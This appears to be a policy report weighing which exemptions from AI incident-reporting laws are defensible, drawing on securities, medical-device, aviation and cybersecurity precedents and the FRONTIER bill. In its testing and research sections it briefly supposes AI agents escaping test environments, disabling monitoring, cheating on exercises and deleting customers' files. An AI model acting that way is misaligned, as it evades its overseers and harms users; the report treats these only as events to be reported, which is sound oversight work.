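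Outsiders don't know how often companies get a delay. In June 2024 a senior Justice Department official said it had happened "on a number of occasions" but gave no figure, according to *Cybersecurity* (2024), a post on a securities law site. By May 2026, 29 companies had filed the mandatory notice, according to a law firm's count that ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) summarises. Two known delays among about 29 notices suggest that companies don't use the exception routinely. Legislators need to know about delays before they can ask about them. AT&T's notice gave the dates of both its delays, and Senator Charles Grassley cited them in a letter to the department about the breach.

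A company gets this delay only if it tells the government at once, so the delay works in almost the opposite way to an exemption from incident reporting. An AI law could copy this by requiring every report on time, to a recipient with security clearance if necessary, and letting an official delay only the information shared with the public or other developers.

That official should not work for the agency whose system failed. The securities rule is weak on this point, because the FBI advises on delays and the Justice Department decides, even when the delay would protect their own investigation. A yearly count of requests, approvals and days of delay would make favouritism easier to spot.

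### All military and security use

The best argument for exempting all military and security use is that sorting secrets from ordinary facts is risky. A dozen reports from one base, each harmless on its own, might together reveal that it has a new targeting system. Officers would also have to do the sorting during a war, when they have little time for forms and a mistake could get people killed.

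Constitutional limits on lawmakers' powers also support some exemptions. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and American states generally can't regulate the federal government without clear permission from Congress, so California probably could not have required the Air Force to report.

These arguments don't justify a complete exemption. Lack of time during a battle is a reason for a later deadline, because reports are written after the event. Constitutional limits determine which legislature can impose a duty to report, but Congress could bind the Pentagon and each EU country could bind its own army. The risk that many reports together could reveal a secret is a stronger argument, and a good reason to keep the reports on a classified network with few readers, as the draft Pentagon programme could do.

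Armies already investigate their own accidents, which is another argument for exempting them. But the Army's missing near-miss reports suggest that internal investigations work least well when people outside the military bear the risk.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, treats national security as a reason to report incidents, though it is usually given as a reason for exemption. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system doesn't pose extreme risks. Anything that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. If a company had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find serious software flaws, and an amateur then found one with its help, the company would have to report this even if nobody had used the flaw.

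The company would have 24 hours to tell a government agency. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to make the same repairs. Ortega modelled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where accidents could also kill thousands of people.

Those rules mostly govern civilian work. Ortega's proposal covers companies' public releases, not an army's own use of AI, so it supports reporting to a security agency more than reporting by one. But an army that relies on a commercial model needs to know about the model's faults as much as any other customer does, and it may be the first to discover them.

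### Inspectors, legislators and published counts

An army unit that used an AI system could report incidents over a classified network to an inspector with security clearance who works outside the unit's chain of command. The inspector could question the operators and read the system's logs. If the fault might affect others, the inspector would write a version of the report without the secrets and pass it on.

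Britain has a similar arrangement for surveillance. Its intelligence agencies and police forces must report certain errors in their use of surveillance powers to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors. The commissioner's office publishes yearly figures. American departments have inspectors general who could do the same for AI, but their jobs are less secure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the Defense Department's.

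The case for reporting to legislators is harder to dismiss. US intelligence agencies must already tell two committees of Congress about significant intelligence failures. But committees have small staffs and depend on agencies to tell them about incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents* that GAO was expected to criticise the Department of Homeland Security for telling Congress late about several cyber incidents. A committee is probably better suited to reviewing serious cases and yearly totals than to receiving every report.

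Published counts would let the public see trends without the details. American technology companies already do this with secret government demands for customers' data, which they report in ranges because the law doesn't let them give exact numbers. Apple received between 13,250 and 13,499 national security requests in the first half of 2017, according to Reuters (2017), more than four times the 2,750 to 2,999 it received a year earlier.

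A defence ministry could likewise publish a range for the number of AI incidents that harmed or endangered civilians. It should publish once a year, after a delay of some months, because an enemy might infer from a sudden jump that a new jamming technique had worked. An inspector would also need to check the count against system logs or other records, because the Army could truthfully have published that its files contained no near misses.

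An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider an exemption. Under the US hazardous waste law, the president can exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time and must report each exemption to Congress. In 1995 President Clinton exempted an Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, where former workers said burning toxic waste had made them ill. Presidents renewed the exemption year after year. An expiry date works better when the exemption ends unless the legislature votes to keep it, and when legislators have figures on the exemption's use before they vote.

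### Private suppliers to military and security users

A supplier can argue that it has to keep classified details secret, because sending them to a state official who lacks a clearance could be a crime. Extra reporting duties might also discourage good companies from selling to the military, and the military can already demand reports in its contracts.

The first argument again concerns information rather than the company. The EU's top court made a similar distinction in 2020, when it held that companies handling data on a government's orders were still subject to EU law. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the US Supreme Court let a state require companies that shipped alcohol to military bases to report every shipment. States have special powers over alcohol, so the case doesn't settle the question for AI, but companies that sell to the military can clearly be subject to some state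 reporting rules.

Contract terms are a poor substitute for a legal duty to report incidents because the customer may have no interest in warning anyone else. An exemption for suppliers is also more likely than the others to move risk to those who need not report. A company can't become part of the military, but it can become a supplier by signing a defence contract or buying a firm that has one.

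A narrower rule would make the supplier report any fault that also affects its civilian product. In practice it could work like this:

1. The contract requires the military customer to tell cleared staff at the supplier when the system fails, since they might not otherwise find out.
2. Those staff check whether the same fault exists in any version that civilians use.
3. If it does, the supplier files an ordinary incident report about the civilian version, without naming the customer, the place or the mission.
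4. If it can't describe the fault without revealing a secret, it asks for a short delay like the one in securities law.
5. A cleared inspector reviews a sample of the faults that the supplier judged to be purely military.

In the earlier example of image-recognition software that injures a soldier, the regulator would hear only about the fault in the border force's copy. This would work only if the law made a fault reportable once it was discovered, even if it had not yet hurt a civilian. Article 73 and most of the state laws' definitions currently do not do this.

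The main objection is that a report on the civilian product could alert an enemy to the same weakness in the military one. That risk is real until a fix is ready, which is a reason to allow the delay. After that, the objection is much weaker, because an enemy can usually buy the civilian product and test it.

### Police and civilian agencies

Police have a good argument for an exemption covering live investigations. A suspect who learned that a face-recognition system fails on people in certain hats could wear one to avoid being identified, and a report about one arrest might expose an informant. Civilian agencies can argue that they already answer to courts, auditors and freedom of information laws.

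But most of what these agencies do with AI is not secret, and almost everyone it could hurt is outside the agencies, such as a man wrongly arrested after a false match or a family that loses its benefits. Courts hear only the cases that somebody brings, and the family may never learn that an AI system flagged its claim.

The AI Act already has a narrower exemption for police. Under Article 26, whose main duties start in December 2027, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. For police, the duty doesn't cover "sensitive operational data". A police force still has to report the incident, but it can leave out details such as an informant's identity. Forces could interpret the phrase too broadly, so an inspector should be able to see what they left out.

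American law enforcement agencies sometimes disclose cyberattacks in a similarly limited way. DiMolfetta's *ATF investigating ‘major’ cyber incident after ransomware group claim* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the ATF, which polices guns and explosives, acknowledged a "major" incident. The agency said it had isolated the affected system from its wider network, but didn't say whether anyone had stolen data. This shows that an agency can confirm an incident without disclosing the sensitive parts, though the ATF might not have done so if criminals hadn't already claimed the attack.

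The White House could extend incident reporting to federal civilian agencies without a new law, by adding a reporting requirement to the budget office's guidance on AI. It could do so soon, because agencies already have to monitor the high-impact AI they use.

### Could the reports themselves leak?

A collection of reports about AI failures would attract spies and criminals, and government systems that hold sensitive records have been breached before. In January 2024 an intruder spent up to four days in a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any of them.

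Three more cases followed in 2026:

- Hackers breached a Homeland Security network through which governments and companies share sensitive but unclassified information, according to DiMolfetta's *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (2026).
- An intruder got into part of the Treasury agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, reported that investigators had no evidence of a breach of the main reports database.
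- Hackers broke into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence. A source told DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, that the problem had not affected classified systems.

These cases justify care about where reports go. A report could be split in two, with the regulator holding an open part that gives the date, the type of system, the severity and whether civilians were at risk. The secret part would stay on the military's classified network, where the inspector could read it. A thief who stole the regulator's files would then learn little, and no single database would hold every weakness.

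Exempting an agency from reporting a fault wouldn't remove the danger of hackers stealing the details, because the agency and its supplier would still need records of the fault to fix it. The hackers who broke into F5 found details of unrepaired flaws in the company's own files, not in a government database.

### A verdict on each exemption

| Exemption | Does the reason apply to reporting? | Substitute channel | What it covers | Outside check | Could outsiders be hurt? |
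|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational details of classified systems | Yes | A cleared inspector could receive them | Information | Possible, through the inspector | Sometimes |
| All military and security use | Partly | Patchy, and mostly internal | A class of use | Very little | Often |
| Private suppliers to those users | Only for classified details | Mostly contract terms | A class of company | Very little | Yes, through shared civilian products |
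| Police and civilian agencies | Only for live investigations and similar secrets | Courts and auditors, in some cases | A class of agency | Partial | Nearly always |

The exemption for operational details can be defended if it only limits who may read them and for how long. An inspector with security clearance should still receive the whole report.

The exemption for all military and security use can't be defended in its present form. A conditional exemption would be reasonable. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would not have to report to a civilian regulator, but they would have to report to an inspector with security clearance and publish a yearly range for the number of incidents that endangered civilians. The legislature would have to renew the exemption every few years.

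Suppliers should not be exempt from reporting a fault that their civilian products share. If the fault is found only in a military version, they can report it to the inspector alone.

Police and civilian agencies have the weakest claim to an exemption. They should report incidents to the same authority as everyone else. They should be able to leave out details that would endanger an informant or a live investigation, but only for as long as the danger lasts.

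## Which exemptions for small developers and for research can be defended?

The case for exempting small developers and universities rests mostly on cost, since they rarely have military secrets. Supporters of these exemptions also argue that regulators could receive more trivial reports than they could handle, and that developers might test their models less thoroughly if they had to report every failure. We can ask the same five questions about these exemptions as about the national security ones, starting with whether the reason for the exemption applies to reporting itself.

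### What one report costs

An official estimate from cybersecurity gives a rough idea. In April 2024 CISA published a draft rule that would make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. It estimated that about 316,000 organisations would file some 210,500 reports over 11 years, at a total cost to industry of $1.4 billion. That works out as

$1.4 billion ÷ 210,500 ≈ $6,650 per report

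$1.4 billion ÷ 316,000 ÷ 11 ≈ $400 per organisation per year

The cost per report includes reading the rule and preserving records, as organisations must, as well as filling in a form. However, CISA had some reason to keep its estimate low because it was proposing the rule. An AI developer might spend far more working out what an agent did, but it would need to do much of that work anyway to fix the fault.

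Audits cost much more than incident reports. By RAND's figures, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act adds about $175,000 a year in audit fees for a company with $50 million in revenue, more than 400 times CISA's yearly average for incident reporting. An audit of an AI developer would check different things and could cost more or less. But the developer would pay for it every year, while most of the cost of incident reporting comes only after an incident.

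Fixed costs are therefore a good reason to excuse small developers from audits and detailed safety plans, but a poor reason to excuse them from reporting. The cost argument for exempting developers from reporting is weakest for frontier developers. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so a $6,650 report would add well under 0.1% to that cost.

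The case for an exemption is stronger for a ten-person firm that builds agents on somebody else's model. The earlier example of a rule for 50,000 such firms assumed that logs and training would cost each firm $2,000 a year. CISA's average is a fifth of that, but it includes many large organisations that already keep good records, so it may be too low for a startup.

### The FRONTIER bill's three tiers

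The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, separates reporting from the more expensive duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

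The table follows the bill's text and the sponsors' summary, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Incident reports; a public transparency report on each new model |
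| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

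A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A startup that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue would need no audit. But it would still have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires only that a report give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the department adds more by regulation. The bill defines reportable events more broadly than the state laws do, counting theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control", but on a natural reading the Hugging Face breach would have qualified.

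The 36-month window also makes the tiers hard to avoid. A developer would gain little by delaying a contract until January, because the revenue would then count towards its total for the next three years.

The bill has two weaknesses. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though the computing needed for a dangerous ability keeps falling. The bill would also block new state duties on incident reporting, which its sponsors intend as a response to the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state probably could not require reports from developers below 10^26 operations.

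LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Combining size with risk

CISA's draft rule covers some organisations because they are large and others because of what they do. Congress required the rule in a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but left CISA to decide who must report. Under the draft, an organisation in one of 16 critical sectors is covered if it passes either of two tests:

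- it is too big to count as a small business, which generally means above a limit of between 100 and 1,500 employees or between $2.25 million and $47 million in revenue, depending on the industry, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Federal Cybersecurity Reporting Rules are on Their Way*;
- it meets a criterion specific to its sector, whatever its size.

The second test covers small organisations whose failure could hurt many people. For example, the draft includes "critical access" hospitals, which are mostly rural and have no more than 25 beds. The first test could cover a large restaurant chain, because restaurants belong to the food and agriculture sector.

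*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that many participants at CISA's public meetings in June 2026 wanted to drop the size test. CISA had raised the possibility in February, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Dropping the test would excuse the restaurant chain but not the rural hospital, which seems sensible if the aim is to learn about dangerous failures.

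An AI law could use the same structure, covering everyone above the computing threshold plus smaller firms whose agents control hospital equipment or act on other people's systems without human approval. The second group would need a much more careful definition than the first, and CISA's experience suggests that writing one takes years.

CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The review can take up to 90 days. The current text is not public, so nobody outside government knows whether the size test has survived (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, whereas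 the state AI laws cover companies and leave out agencies.

### How the medical device regulator lost sight of its own reports

Some participants at CISA's meetings feared that its broad definition of an incident would overwhelm the agency with low-value reports. The worry is reasonable, because reading reports costs money too. CISA expected the rule to cost the government $1.2 billion, or about $5,700 per report.

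The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried to solve this problem with an exemption. Manufacturers normally have to report each serious injury or malfunction separately, and the reports appear in a public database called MAUDE. Many describe problems that the agency already knows about. From the late 1990s, the FDA let manufacturers apply to send some of these reports in bulk, as "alternative summary reports". Reports of deaths still had to go into MAUDE, but the summaries went into an internal database.

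The exemption lasted almost 20 years and covered 108 kinds of device, including dental implants and pacemaker leads. Jewett, who investigated it for the news service KFF Health News, found that few patients, doctors or even FDA officials knew the internal database existed. Outsiders could request the data under freedom of information law, but an answer could take up to two years.

Surgical staplers show how much this left out of the public record. Surgeons use them to close wounds and seal tissue inside the body, and a misfire can cause serious bleeding. In 2016 the manufacturer Covidien reported 84 injuries or malfunctions in MAUDE, while nearly 10,000 incidents went into the hidden database, so the public record held less than 1% of that year's total.

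Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler malfunction, surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced the same thing or knew a colleague who had. When he later learned of the exemption, he said "it seemed like a cover-up", according to *Hidden Harm*, the March 2019 KFF Health News investigation that brought the programme to wide attention. The investigation found that at least 1.1 million incidents had entered the hidden database since 2016 alone.

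The FDA then did its own count and found that staplers had been involved in more than 110,000 injuries and malfunctions between 2011 and 2018, and that the public record had left out more than 56,000 of the malfunctions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*. The agency ended the programme and in June 2019 released all 5.7 million hidden records. Lupkin (2019) reported that blood glucose meters, which people with diabetes use at home, had the most incidents of any device. In 2021 the FDA moved staplers for internal use into a stricter category that requires review before sale.

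This was concealment, because the same companies went on making the same devices. But it could still have hurt patients, since surgeons chose their instruments without knowing how often each one failed. The companies had done what the exemption required, and the FDA had the reports. The substitute channel failed because almost nobody outside the agency could see them.

Since 2018 the FDA has had a better way to handle repetitive reports. Manufacturers of many devices can report malfunctions in quarterly batches, which go into the public database and include the number of events. They must still report injuries and deaths separately.

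AI regulators could borrow this arrangement for minor or familiar failures. They should also be careful about how they combine reports into anonymised totals. If California announced only that it had received 40 reports in a year, nobody could tell whether 35 of them involved the same kind of agent. The FRONTIER bill would give Congress and the president only combined, anonymised figures. Other developers would learn much more from totals for each type of system and failure, which wouldn't have to name a company.

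### Protecting people who report near misses

Aviation handles the fear of reporting differently. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly crashed in the same way on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme for such near misses the following year. But pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976. It works like this:

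1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts read it and may contact the person to ask questions.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, then add the account to a database that anyone can search. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the person broke a rule. But it won't suspend their licence or fine them if they reported within 10 days, the mistake was accidental and they have had no violation in the past five years.

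The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and aircraft operators have a separate duty to report accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports don't measure how often near misses happen. Someone also has to act on them. Pilots had voluntarily reported close calls near Reagan National Airport, but their reports did not prevent the collision there in January 2025.

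*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says that the FAA has at least eight voluntary schemes for different groups of aviation workers, and warns that fines can deter the people a scheme is meant to learn from. As an example of why coverage matters, it cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, through more than 10 sources. An AI scheme would similarly need reports from the tester who saw an agent escape and the customer whose files the agent deleted, as well as from the developer.

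Congress has already put similar protection into a mandatory reporting system. Under CIRCIA, regulators may not base enforcement on the contents of a company's report, the report is exempt from freedom of information requests, and a company doesn't waive legal privilege by submitting one. The FRONTIER bill offers little of this. It makes reports confidential, but the section that creates the reporting duty doesn't stop the government from using a report against the developer. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, and could sue developers for violations. A small developer facing fines of up to $1 million a day might reasonably consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

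### Testing before release

The fear of reporting matters most in testing, because tests are meant to make models fail. A developer that runs a hundred difficult tests will find more alarming behaviour than one that runs five. If every finding must be reported, and reports lead to fines or bad press, the more careful developer is penalised for testing more. This is a serious argument for an exemption, and unlike many others, it concerns reporting itself.

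It doesn't justify excluding the whole testing stage, as Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act largely does. American drug law assumes that the regulator needs more information before approval, because the drug's effects are not yet well understood. A company running a clinical trial must tell the FDA within 15 days about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening. Side effects that the company has already listed as expected don't need an urgent report.

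AI developers could do much the same. Before a hacking test, the developer would write down what it expects the model to try and where the test environment ends. The developer would not have to report the model for cheating on the exercise, but would have to report it for reaching the internet without permission, entering somebody else's system or disabling the monitoring. A developer might try to avoid reports by listing every imaginable failure as expected, so it should always have to report a model that leaves the test environment.

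The FRONTIER bill comes close to this in its treatment of tests. Giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer need not publish a transparency report first. But the duty to report incidents applies whether or not the developer has deployed the model. Only the rule on deception excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour, so a model's escape during a test could still be reportable. The department would need to define "loss of control" narrowly enough to leave out an agent that opens the wrong file inside its test environment.

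### University research

Universities argue that their projects are small, that they publish what they find, and that reporting rules could discourage students from trying new things. Very few universities could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so New York's exemption for academic research makes little difference for now. The FRONTIER bill has no such exemption in its definitions and would treat a university that crossed the threshold like any other developer.

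The stronger objection to an exemption is that academic experiments can hurt outsiders even when they use little computing power. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread from computer to computer and copied itself much faster than he had intended. It disabled thousands of machines, by a common estimate about a tenth of those then on the internet. The University of Toronto's experiment with an AI-powered worm shows that researchers now have reason to build far more capable ones.

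Universities already report accidents in other fields. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, require laboratories that work with modified genes to have a biosafety committee and report significant accidents, generally within 30 days. The committee knows the work and can handle minor problems itself. It must include at least two people from outside the institution, which makes it harder for a university to hide a serious problem.

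A similar committee could be a good alternative channel for reporting incidents in AI research. It would keep a log of failures, pass on any that affected people or computers outside the project, and publish a yearly count. A company that funded or supplied the project should still have to meet its own duty to report. Otherwise it could avoid reporting to a public authority by moving a dangerous experiment to a university.

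### Open-source release

People who publish AI models for free can fairly object to reporting duties, because they can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers, and many are volunteers with no lawyers or revenue. A rule that made hobbyists responsible for finding every misuse of their models would probably stop them from publishing.

But the complaint about having to look for incidents doesn't justify letting a developer withhold a serious one it learns about. When the developer can't observe a copy of its model, a report from someone else is often the only warning other users of that model could get.

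AI laws could copy a distinction in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties were due to start in September 2026. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software must report a flaw that attackers are exploiting if they are involved in developing the software, but they don't face the Act's fines. Volunteers who only contribute code don't have to report.

The FRONTIER bill does not exempt open models. It lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that would require a new transparency report, if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It would also let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, so a hospital that found a modified open model attacking its network could tell the department directly. The department would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. This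 is a poor arrangement for open models, because the public may see most of the incidents involving them.

### A verdict on each exemption

| Exemption | Does the reason apply to reporting? | Substitute channel | What it covers | Outside check | Could outsiders be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | Only weakly, since a report costs far less than an audit | Usually none | A class of company | Little, since developers calculate their own computing figures | Yes |
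| Academic research | Only weakly | Possible, through a university committee | A class of institution or purpose | Published papers, which may leave out accidents | Sometimes |
| Open-source release | Yes, for incidents the developer can't see | Possible, through reports from users | A way of releasing a model | Good for the model, poor for its use | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes, if reports lead to punishment | Usually none | A stage of work | Very little | Yes, if the model leaves the test |

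Small developers should be exempt from audits and detailed safety plans, but those that train frontier models should still have to report incidents. Other small firms should have to report only if their agents can do serious damage without a human approving each step, and a short form should be enough.

Universities should not have a general exemption. They can report minor failures to a committee with outside members, as long as a public authority is told about any that affect people or systems outside the project.

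Publishers of open models should be exempt from searching for incidents they cannot see. Organisations that develop these models should report the serious incidents they learn about, and regulators should have to read users' reports. Hobbyists can reasonably be exempt.

An exemption for testing is defensible for failures that stay inside the test. It should end when a model escapes the test environment or defeats the monitoring. A regulator should not fine a developer for an honest mistake that led to such a failure if the developer reports it promptly.
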